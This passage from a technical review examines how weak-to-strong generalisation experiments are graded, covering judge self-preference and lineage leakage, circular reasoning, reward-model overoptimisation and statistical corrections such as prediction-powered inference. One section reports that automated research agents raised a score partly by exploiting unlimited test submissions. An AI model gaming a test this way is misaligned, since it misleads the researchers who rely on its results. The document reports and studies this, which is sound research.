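| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions as judges | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

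In those two rows, the new student never saw the judge's own text, but leakage was almost as high as with direct training. This matters for weak-to-strong experiments, where students commonly learn from a weak supervisor that learned from a stronger model.

The leakage score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two writers and judges, averaging −0.1% for the Mistral student and 1.7% for a Qwen student. That may mean neither judge favoured its own student. But the score measures only differences between the two judges, so it would also be close to zero if both had similar tastes and overrated both students.

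Leakage depended heavily on the kind of training. Fine-tuning on written answers produced the 23.6% in the table, while DPO on the judges' preferences between answers produced 5.2%. Putting a few of the writer's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced −2.7%. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe.

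Much of the preference seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on subjective ones, such as writing tasks.

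Most of these experiments compare one judge with another, so they can't show which judge was more accurate. A smaller test checked GPT-4's choices against human verdicts on comparisons that involved Vicuna, Alpaca and other models trained on GPT output. GPT-4 wrongly chose these models' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. This is some evidence that leakage is a real error, although GPT-4 might also overrate such answers for reasons unrelated to lineage.

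### From GPT-4's answers to GPT-4o's verdicts

One of the studies with a documented chain from training data to judge is Ye and colleagues' experiment on SaferPaca, the instruction-following dataset.

1. **Original answers.** The training set has 10,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote the answers to 9,500 general instructions, and the other 500 are safety examples with answers from an earlier dataset.
2. **Weak supervisor.** Gemma 2B learns from the original answers in half of this set.
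3. **Student.** Gemma answers the prompts in the other half, and Mistral 7B learns from Gemma's answers.
4. **Ceiling.** Another copy of Mistral 7B learns from original answers, most of them GPT-4's.
5. **Judge.** GPT-4o compares each model's answers with reference answers.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o belong to the same family, so all three arms descend from a model related to the judge. The nearest match in the leakage experiments is the row for closely related versions, which averaged 8.9%.

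The supervisor and the ceiling were trained directly on GPT-4's text, while the student was trained on Gemma's imitation of it. If some of GPT-4's style is lost in that extra step, GPT-4o will favour the student least, and the student's gain over its supervisor will look too small. The experiments with an intermediate model suggest that little is lost. Li and colleagues also found more leakage in smaller students, which would favour the 2-billion-parameter supervisor. The known links therefore give no reason to think that leakage created the student's gain, and some reason to think that it made the gain look smaller.

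The comparison between training methods is more vulnerable to leakage. The supervisor that compared answers in this experiment had learned to prefer the original answers, mostly GPT-4's, to rougher ones from a partly trained Gemma. Both DPO and iterative label refinement (ILR) used the supervisor's choices, but ILR fine-tunes a new student on the chosen answers, and leakage was much higher with fine-tuning than with DPO. Some of ILR's lead under GPT-4o could therefore come from leakage.

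Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because ILR also won on mathematics and database queries, where no model acted as judge. In the experiment with paid workers, the supervision came from people rather than a model. They wrote the first demonstrations, under instructions not to use ChatGPT, and made the comparisons. GPT-4o still preferred the students trained with ILR.

### From UltraFeedback to GPT-4's verdicts

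*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* takes its prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset known for GPT-4's ratings, but replaces those ratings with new ones.

1. **Candidate answers.** The weak model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. **Preferences.** A reward model called ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores them, and the best and worst become a training pair.
3. **Weak supervisor.** DPO trains the weak model on these pairs.
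4. **Student.** The versions of the weak model from before and after DPO together generate the answers that train the student.
5. **Judge.** GPT-4-1106-preview grades the results.

GPT-4 appears only at the last step, but its preferences could have reached the student earlier if ArmoRM was trained on GPT-4's ratings. The paper doesn't describe ArmoRM's training data, so this leakage is unconfirmed. If it occurred, it would favour the trained student over the same model before training, which is the comparison the paper uses to report its gain.

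The confirmed link is at the grading stage. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge also wrote the comparison answers, and on Arena-Hard, an earlier GPT-4 wrote them. If the judge overrates its own answers, the win rates of all arms fall together.

Overrating the comparison answers can shrink the measured gain even when the judge treats all three arms alike. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, an accurate judge gave the supervisor, student and ceiling win rates of 11.9%, 26.9% and 50.0%. If the judge overrates the comparison answers by half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, the win rates become 7.6%, 18.2% and 37.8%. The student's gain over its supervisor falls from 15 percentage points to about 11, and PGR falls from 0.39 to 0.35.

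The paper's other graders give some idea of whether this happened. Human raters, who graded a tenth of the material, gave slightly higher win rates than GPT-4, which fits GPT-4 overrating its own comparison answers. GPT-5 gave lower win rates than GPT-4, although it hadn't written those answers. Self-preference doesn't explain that result, but family preference or a stricter judge could. ConG raised the Qwen student's average win rate by nearly the same amount under both models, 17.5 points with GPT-4 and 17.3 with GPT-5.

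## Circular reasoning in model-graded results

A judge with no shared lineage can still leave a study open to a logical objection. Researchers usually trust a gold judge because its verdicts have agreed with people's. They then use it on outputs that people haven't graded, or where they think people grade badly. The charge of circularity has three steps:

1. **Borrowed authority.** The only reason to trust a judge is that it agrees with some standard outside itself.
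2. **Missing standard.** The experiment uses the judge where that standard is absent or disputed.
3. **Circular result.** Nothing independent supports the judge's verdicts there, so a gain measured by them assumes what the experiment should show.

The argument works against some experiments and fails against others, depending on where the labels came from and what the study concludes.

### The same argument about search engines

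Researchers who study search systems raised this objection before the first weak-to-strong paper appeared. They test a system with relevance judgements, which are labels showing which documents answer a query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) points out that a model able to write these labels could also run the search. It would then be graded against its own labels and might get a perfect score. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) adds that treating a model's labels as ideal makes it impossible to measure anything better than that model.

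*Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (2025, not Soumik's paper of a similar name) describes a 2024 competition in which a system built with model-made judgements consistently scored higher under automatic grading than under human grading. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that using one language model to judge another makes an evaluation invalid however good the judge is, because the score reflects both how useful the output is and how much it sounds like a language model.

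When the judge's own answer serves as the key, no answer can score better than the judge's. This limit doesn't strictly apply when the judge compares two finished answers. Judging this way also doesn't guarantee that students will outscore their supervisor. In the ConG experiments, GPT-4 scored students fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's answers below the supervisor itself. The experiment does assume that the judge can recognise quality in these particular outputs, which may be false but can be tested.

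*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* also gives two replies to the objection, both of which apply to weak-to-strong experiments. A judge may be too expensive to use as the working system, or it may have information the system lacks, such as a reference answer.

### What the judge's authority rests on

Most judges are trusted because their scores agree with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this usual check as convergent validity, where a new measure counts as valid if it correlates with an accepted one. However, researchers disagree about what human judgement is and how to collect it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a judge fine-tuned on human labels inherits the labellers' biases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that people sometimes choose an answer without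 having a real preference. If so, a judge's agreement with those choices is not evidence that the judge is valid.

Gold labels can also lead to a poor choice of judge. Researchers often reduce several people's ratings to one gold label, even when the raters disagree for good reasons. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a judge selected by its agreement with such labels can perform up to 34% worse than one selected by better methods.

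These are reasons to trust judges less, but they don't make an argument circular. If nobody has graded the student's answers, trusting the judge on them is ordinary extrapolation from outputs where someone has checked its grades. The extrapolation can fail, especially if weak supervision has made the student write differently from the models in the original check.

The charge of circular reasoning is more serious when a study concludes that the human labels are wrong. If researchers trusted the judge because it agreed with human labels, that conclusion removes part of their reason to trust it.

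A model trained on many noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. A reward model can average out errors in a similar way across thousands of comparisons. But if all five people overrate long answers, their majority vote will too, and so will a reward model trained on their labels.

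Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a student can outperform the noisy labels it learned from. A reward model trained on human preferences is such a student, so researchers who trust its scores over human judgments are assuming that weak-to-strong generalisation has already worked for that model.

### A small supervisor that matched human labels

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) is the hardest case for this argument. It tests whether a very small model can replace people as a source of preference labels.

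1. **Weak supervisor.** OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, learned from part of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.
2. **Weak labels.** It then labelled the remaining pairs. The preferred reply was the one whose probability preference training had raised more, relative to the model before that training. These labels agreed with the human ones on 60.6% of pairs.
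3. **Student.** A larger model learned to reproduce the preferred replies, then went through DPO on the pairs.
4. **Ceiling.** Another copy of the larger model had the same training on the same pairs, but with human labels.

A gold reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored the results. Tao and Li also tried two other small supervisors.

| Source of labels | Gold reward of the OPT-1.3B student | Gold reward of the Mistral-7B student |
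|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

The students trained on weak labels scored higher in five of the six comparisons. Two other gold reward models also favoured the OPT-125M labels. But the five students that GPT-4 assessed all had win rates close to 50%. Tao and Li used only 100 prompts for this test, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

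The lead for OPT-1.3B is also uncertain. Over five other random splits of the data, the average score was 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, larger than the 0.14 difference. This is good evidence that the weak labels roughly matched the human labels on this measure, but not that they were better.

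Burns and colleagues found a PGR of only about 10% on human preference data, measured by accuracy in predicting people's choices. Tao and Li argue that human preferences are too noisy for this accuracy to be a good measure, so they instead use reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench as judges. But RewardBench tests reward models against labelled preferences, so Tao and Li question one set of preference labels using judges that ranked highly because they agreed with another set.

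### What happened when the labels contradicted people

Tao and Li then split the weak labels into those that matched the human choice and those that contradicted it. Training OPT-1.3B on the contradicting labels alone still raised its gold reward by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for the full set. In an appendix, they repeat the experiment with human labels that they reversed at random.

| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward | Change from the untrained student |
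|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | +2.61 |
| Weak labels that matched people's | 100% | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Weak labels that contradicted people's | 0% | 4.01 | +1.79 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 | +1.69 |
| The unreversed labels from that set | 100% | 4.57 | +2.35 |
| The reversed labels from that set | 0% | 1.53 | −0.69 |

Tao and Li take the 1.79 as a sign that human labels are unreliable. On the disputed pairs, the gold reward model scored the weak supervisor's choice higher 44.3% of the time. But the score might instead rise after almost any fine-tuning. OPT-1.3B had not been trained as an assistant before the experiment, so learning to answer like one might be enough to raise the score.

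The last row of the table rules out the strongest version of the rival explanation. The student in that row had as much training data as the one with the contradicting weak labels, and its labels also always disagreed with people, but it performed worse than the untrained model.

The two sets differ because most of the weak supervisor's disagreements with human labels were on near ties. Across the whole dataset, the reply that people preferred scored about 1.5 points higher than the one they rejected, so reversing labels at random teaches a student to prefer clearly worse replies. On the pairs where the weak supervisor's label contradicted the human one, the gap was only 0.36 points. GPT-4 also had difficulty choosing between the replies in these pairs. When it judged each pair in a sample ten times, it gave its majority answer 66% of the time on disputed pairs and 84% on the others (the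 minimum possible is 50%).

This also explains why the weak labels did better than human labels with the same share of random reversals (+2.61 against +1.69). Random errors were easier to overcome in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but they did more damage here because many of them fell on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

A milder version of the rival explanation is still possible, in which fine-tuning on decent replies produces much of the gain even with uninformative labels. A straight line between the two randomly reversed sets with 0% and 60.6% agreement would put the gain from coin-toss labels at about 1.3, half of the full 2.61. That is a rough guess, since the two sets differ in size and the relationship may not be linear. Training a student on coin-toss labels would settle the matter, as would stopping one after supervised fine-tuning, but the paper includes neither test.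 It does show that DPO without supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 1.61 with weak labels and 1.55 with human ones.

The noisy-labels explanation can't account for why students with weak labels would come out ahead, because both judges rated the human labels slightly better on the pairs where the two sets differ. The gold reward model scored the weak supervisor's choice higher on 44.3% of those pairs and the human choice higher on most of the rest, and GPT-4 chose the weak supervisor's label 46% of the time. The 44.3% figure also doesn't show that people were often wrong, because a judge that could barely tell the replies apart would produce a similar figure even if people had been right every time.

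Tao and Li also tried GPT-4 as the supervisor. Measured by gold reward, its labels helped OPT-1.3B less than the 125-million-parameter model's labels did. If this result is accurate, GPT-4's preferences are a poor check on the other gold reward scores, but if GPT-4 is the better judge, the gold reward scores are doubtful.

Most plausibly, the weak labels did the student little harm because they differed from human labels mainly on near ties. The pattern across the controls supports this explanation, whether or not the gold reward model is a better judge than people.

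### When two judges disagree about the winner

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger students and two more preference training methods. Its gold measure is the share of prompts on which a student's answer scores higher than the same model's answer after supervised fine-tuning alone. The measure therefore leaves out much of the improvement from just learning to answer like an assistant.

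For one student, the two judges reversed the order. This was OPT-13B, trained on HH-RLHF with a variant of DPO called IPO.

| Source of labels | Gold reward measure | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.2% | 43.7% |
| Weak supervisor, using Tao and Li's method | 62.8% | 33.5% |

Weak labels beat human labels on the gold reward but lose to them when GPT-4 is the judge, so a study that reported only one of these measures would reach a conclusion that the other contradicts. The comparison is flawed because each result comes from a single run and the paper is inconsistent about the source of the comparison answer. The GPT-4 prompt shown in the paper uses the dataset's preferred reply, but the results table attributes the answer to the fine-tuned model.

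The disagreement wasn't isolated, however. The main results include 12 comparisons on datasets with real human labels. The weak labels came out ahead in six when judged by the gold reward measure and in five when judged by GPT-4, and the winners differed between the two judges in five. We would expect about this pattern if the two sources of labels were equally useful and chance decided most of the comparisons.

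The results on summaries of Reddit posts are less favourable to weak labels. Tao and Li found that weak labels did better than human labels for all four sizes of OPT student. Afzali and colleagues used the same gold reward model and found that human labels did better for all four, with an average win rate of 55.2% compared with 50.0% for weak labels. The win rate measures how often a student beats its own supervised fine-tuned version, so 50% means no improvement. The two findings may both be correct, since Tao and Li compared average scores rather than win rates.

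On HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues found that a supervisor trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with people on only 52.1% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet the four OPT students trained on labels from this kind of supervisor averaged 61.2% on the gold measure, compared with 59.9% for students trained on human labels. This supports the milder rival explanation. Either preference training raises this score even when the labels are nearly uninformative, or the labels contain useful information that the agreement rate misses.

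Using a better weak supervisor, Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on only the 30% of pairs about which the supervisor was most confident. The average gold measure rose from 66.7% to 70.0%. Dropping near ties could explain the gain if clear pairs hold most of the useful information, but so could a gold reward model that shares the supervisor's preferences.

### When the judge is right by definition

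The circularity charge fails completely against one kind of experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model, or proxy. The proxy should help at first, but with enough training, the language model starts to exploit its mistakes and true quality falls. Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of labels, so the researchers used another reward model instead.

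1. **Gold reward model.** A reward model with 6 billion parameters defines the true quality of every answer.
2. **Labels.** It labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one to which it gives the higher score.
3. **Proxies.** Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels.
4. **Optimisation.** A language model tries to score highly on a proxy, either through reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy likes best.
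5. **Measurement.** The gold reward model scores the answers.

For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

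The gold reward model produced the labels in this experiment, so the proxy's task is to learn the gold model's preferences, and the gold model's score is the correct measure of whether it succeeded. That score doesn't need to match anyone else's judgment. If the gold model overrates long answers, then long answers are better in this artificial setting.

The drawback of using a gold reward model is that the findings are about that model rather than about people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may predict a gold reward model's judgments more easily than people's.

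This design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, had a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of labelled pairs, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When data is the limiting factor, squaring the number of pairs raises the limit by only about 41%. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Testing the formula took hundreds of thousands of consistent labels and an exact measure of true quality. A gold reward model can supply both because its scores are defined as the true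 quality.

Tao and Li cite Gao and colleagues as a precedent for scoring with gold reward, but they adopted only the measurement step. People labelled Tao and Li's original data, so the experiment has two standards, the human labels and the gold reward, and nothing in the design determines which is right when they conflict.

A weak-to-strong experiment could avoid this by copying the whole design. The gold reward model would label the training data for the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, then score both of them and the student. PGR would measure how much of the gap in those scores between the weak supervisor and the ceiling the student recovered. This would be a sound way to compare training methods, but it couldn't show that the student had become more useful to people.

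### Tuning a method against its grader

Researchers can also introduce circular reasoning without noticing, by trying many versions of a method and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The judge's preferences then shape the method even if the judge never labelled any training data.

Anthropic's automated research project shows how strong this pressure can be, even when people provide the labels. The agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on human-labelled chat preferences, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the gains came from exploiting the test, and limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

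For the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4, Wen and colleagues chose one of the top methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. One possible reason is that the method had been tuned against the test. Another is that it needs the untrained model's own preferences, and the researchers suspect that their simple way of extracting them failed.

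Luck alone can produce a large apparent gain. In the earlier worked example, a test with 500 prompts measured a true PGR of one third with a standard error of about 0.13. If researchers tried 100 equally good versions with independent errors, the highest measured PGR would average about 0.66. Reusing the same prompts makes the errors similar, which shrinks this effect but doesn't usually remove it.

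Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the measured score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. If the error averages zero, it becomes:

expected true lead = measured lead × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If true quality and error vary equally across versions, a version that appears to be 10 points better than the average version is really 5 points better, on average.

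Testing on new prompts removes the part of a method's lead that came from luck with the old prompts, but not the part that came from matching the judge's biases, because the judge has the same biases on new prompts. To remove that part too, researchers need to choose the method with one judge and report its results with a different standard. GPT-5's check on the ConG results is reassuring on this point, though GPT-5 may share biases with GPT-4.

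A method that gets high scores from a gold judge by adopting a certain tone is much harder to disqualify than one that exploits an answer key, because the tone may be part of what makes an answer good.

### Does a stronger judge defeat the purpose?

Weak-to-strong experiments simulate a future in which nobody can reliably supervise the most capable models. Using a stronger model as the judge can seem to contradict this, because that model could train the student directly and no weak supervisor would be needed.

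The objection is mistaken because the stronger judge is a tool for measuring the results, not part of the situation under study. Burns and colleagues withheld the correct answers from the student and used them to measure what weak supervision had achieved. A stronger judge serves the same purpose in open-ended tasks. When GPT-4 graded OPT-1.3B in 2024, it was far more capable than the student, but the experiment was still a fair analogy for people supervising a superhuman model.

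This defence holds only if the judge's verdicts stay out of the student's training, as the answer key did. Researchers who tune their method against the judge break this condition, because the student then benefits from supervision that people in the simulated future wouldn't have.

Some studies don't need the defence. Tao and Li, and Afzali and colleagues, present weak supervisors largely as a way to save money. An expensive judge can be affordable for grading a few hundred answers even if labelling 100,000 training pairs with it would cost too much.

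The defence stops working when the student is the strongest model available. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* remarks that anyone with a superhuman judge of relevance would use it as the search system. Similarly, a developer with a model stronger than the student would probably want to study that model instead. At the frontier, the judge can be no stronger than the student, and it may miss the same things as the weak supervisor. Giving the judge extra information, such as a reference answer, can partly make up for this. Otherwise, researchers have to base the measurement on trusted labels, and the judge can at best reduce how many they need.

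Developers could instead test a method on weaker students, where a stronger judge exists, and then apply it at the frontier. But the method may not work at the larger scale, as the Sonnet 4 trial shows.

Anthropic suggests another way to avoid needing a stronger judge. If weak-to-strong methods work across tasks with clear scores, developers could use them to train models that evaluate work on tasks without clear scores. But researchers would be trusting those evaluators because the training method had worked on tasks with answer keys, and they would still need independent evidence that it works on tasks without them.

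## Checking and correcting a judge with trusted labels

Researchers can check a model-graded gain by having a different judge grade the same answers. To correct the measured gain, they need trusted labels, which are verdicts from a source they accept as more reliable than the judge, such as experts. Labeling a random sample of answers from each arm is enough to remove the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate is much less precise than the judge's scores appear to be.

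### Re-grading the same answers

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, GPT-5 re-graded the results that GPT-4 had judged, and human raters re-graded a 10% sample of them. The table shows how many percentage points ConG added to each student's average win rate.

| Student | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

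GPT-5's average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than GPT-4's, and the human raters' were 1 to 4 points higher. But each grader's scores differed from GPT-4's by a similar amount for every method, so the differences mostly cancel when we subtract one method's score from another's. The gain is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of using GPT-4, a 2023 model, as the judge.

The result could still come from a preference that all the graders share. OpenAI developed both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 is a weak check on GPT-4. In the paper's example about Kevlar, the untrained student answered in one paragraph and the ConG student in numbered sections. People also tend to favour numbered sections, so the human raters may have rewarded the layout too.

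The human raters are the more independent check, but the paper barely describes who they were or how they worked. A tenth of the prompts would be about 80 from AlpacaEval 2 and 50 from Arena-Hard. With samples this small, chance alone would typically move the measured gain by around 5 points. Both human results are within 0.6 points of GPT-4's, which is closer than samples this size would normally produce, and the paper doesn't explain why.

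The re-grading also covers only versions of the strong student. Only GPT-4 graded the weak supervisor, so no other grader has checked the Qwen student's 14.9-point lead over its supervisor.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can work backwards from its score. Rearranging the earlier formula for the judged score, m, gives the true accuracy, a, in terms of the judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f:

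a = (m − f) / (t − f)

Medical statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and the judge scores the weak supervisor at 48%, the corrected score is (0.48 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 40%.

The correction fixes PGR only if researchers estimate t and f separately for each arm. In the table, the judge is more lenient towards the student, with f = 0.3 for the student's answers and 0.2 for the other arms' answers.

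| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.33 |
| Judged score | 48% | 60% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Corrected with f = 0.2 for every arm | 40% | 57% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Corrected with each arm's own rates | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.33 |

Using the same pair of rates for every arm doesn't change PGR, because it shifts and rescales all three scores by the same amounts. This is true of any shared pair, including averages across the three arms.

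To estimate the rates for one arm, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with trusted labels on a random sample of the arm's answers. With 100 labelled answers from the student, half of them correct, the corrected score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The share of those answers that experts marked correct has a standard error of 5 points, so using the expert labels alone is more precise than correcting the judge's score. Shen and colleagues note that the correction is sensitive to noise in the estimated rates when labels are scarce. The problem is worse with a poor judge. If t − f is 0.2, a 1-point error in the judged score becomes a 5-point error in the corrected score.

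### Labels from weaker models' answers

A researcher with few labels might check the judge on an older model's answers and assume it is equally accurate on the student's. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (September 2025). They trained judges on weaker models' answers and measured how well those judges graded stronger models' answers.

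The main experiment used competition mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions. The table gives the judges' accuracy on questions they had not seen in training, with DPO as the training method.

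| Judge | Untrained: weaker models' answers | Untrained: stronger models' answers | Trained on weaker: weaker models' answers | Trained on weaker: stronger models' answers | Trained on stronger: stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

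All three judges were less accurate on stronger models' answers, but this was already true before training, so the drop doesn't show that learning from weaker answers harmed them. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot. In the last two columns, judges trained on stronger models' answers did 4 to 7 points better on those answers, which is better evidence that the training data mattered. Across all the training methods in this experiment, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and it was smaller on MMLU-Pro.

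Testing the judges on familiar questions also inflated their scores. The Mistral judge trained on stronger answers scored 79.1% on new answers to questions from its training data, compared with 69.7% on new questions.

These judges were fairly small and graded tasks with answer keys, so the size of the drop may not carry over to GPT-4o grading a page of advice. But if a judge gets worse at telling good answers from bad ones as the models it grades improve, weak-to-strong experiments have a problem: trusted labels on the supervisor's answers will overstate the judge's accuracy on the other two arms. The same problem can affect gold reward models trained on preference data from older models.

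### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, combines a small labelled sample with a large number of judge verdicts. It doesn't need separate estimates of t and f:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

The second term estimates the judge's bias on this model and removes it. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample from the same set. If experts graded only the short or easy answers, the method would apply the wrong correction to the rest.

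Suppose a weak supervisor and its student each answer 10,400 prompts. A judge grades all the answers, and experts also grade 400 from each model. The supervisor's true score is 40% and the student's is 50%, but the researchers don't know this.

| | Weak supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on 10,000 unlabelled answers | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Judge's score on 400 labelled answers | 50.0% | 58.5% |
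| Experts' score on the same 400 answers | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Experts' score minus judge's score | −8.0 points | −9.5 points |
| PPI estimate | 40.0% | 50.5% |

The estimated gain is 10.5 points. Its margin of error depends on how much the judge's verdicts vary and, more importantly, on how much its errors vary:

variance of an estimate = variance of verdicts / 10,000 + variance of errors / 400

In the labelled sample, the judge accepted 48 of the supervisor's answers that experts rejected and rejected 16 that they accepted. For the student, these numbers were 58 and 20. The variance of the errors is then 0.154 for the supervisor and 0.186 for the student. Treating the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the gain is

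√(0.250/10,000 + 0.240/10,000 + 0.154/400 + 0.186/400) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 16.4 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the two terms divided by 400. Having the judge grade another 100,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

An improved version gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

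Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the labels, and is about 0.65 for the supervisor and 0.61 for the student. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. The weight also converts between scales, so this version works for a gold reward model whose scores are in different units from the experts' marks.

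| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0 points | 10.6 to 13.4 |
| Expert labels alone | 7.0 points | 0.1 to 13.9 |
| Basic PPI | 10.5 points | 4.6 to 16.4 |
| PPI with the best weights | 9.2 points | 3.9 to 14.5 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is the only one that does not contain the true gain of 10 points. The last method is about as precise as using 680 expert labels per model without a judge.

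Estimating PGR also requires labels for the ceiling. With 400 expert labels for each of the three arms (1,200 in total) and a true ceiling score of 70%, the standard error of PGR is about 0.08. A student that recovered a third of the gap could therefore easily appear to have recovered anywhere from 17% to 49% of it.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

In April 2026, Shen and colleagues proposed a method that gives a more precise estimate but introduces a small bias. It finds the values of a, t and f that make the observed data most probable. The labelled answers provide four counts, one for each combination of correct or incorrect and accepted or rejected by the judge. The unlabelled answers provide two, the number accepted and the number rejected.

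With few labels, this search can settle on implausible error rates, so the method restricts t and f to ranges calculated from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge accepted 22 of 25 correct answers, the method keeps t between about 0.77 and 0.93. If it accepted 8 of 25 incorrect ones, the method keeps f between about 0.23 and 0.44. These are 75% credible intervals, so the true rate will sometimes fall outside them. They narrow with more labels.

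Shen and colleagues tested the method on a toxic-comment classifier and on a chatbot's unsafe answers. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods, equivalent to the gain from roughly 10% more labels. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It cut the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to the gain from roughly 40% more labels, and improved most when labels were scarce.

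A wrong bound can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove, for the simpler case where researchers fix t and f at exact values, that the bias from wrong values doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so with enough labels a method without constraints is more accurate. Mistakes in f matter more when most answers are wrong, as with the weak supervisor in the worked example, and mistakes in t matter more when most are right, as with the ceiling.

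The paper suggests that future work could transfer a judge's error rates from a task with many labels to one with few. In a weak-to-strong experiment, transferring them from the supervisor's answers to the student's would bias the result if the judge is more lenient towards the student, and the bounds would exclude the true rate.

Researchers can also choose more carefully which answers to label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures how well the judge agrees with other AI judges on each one. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, or needed 32.5% fewer labels. It saved an estimated $1,041.67 on a medical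 dataset.

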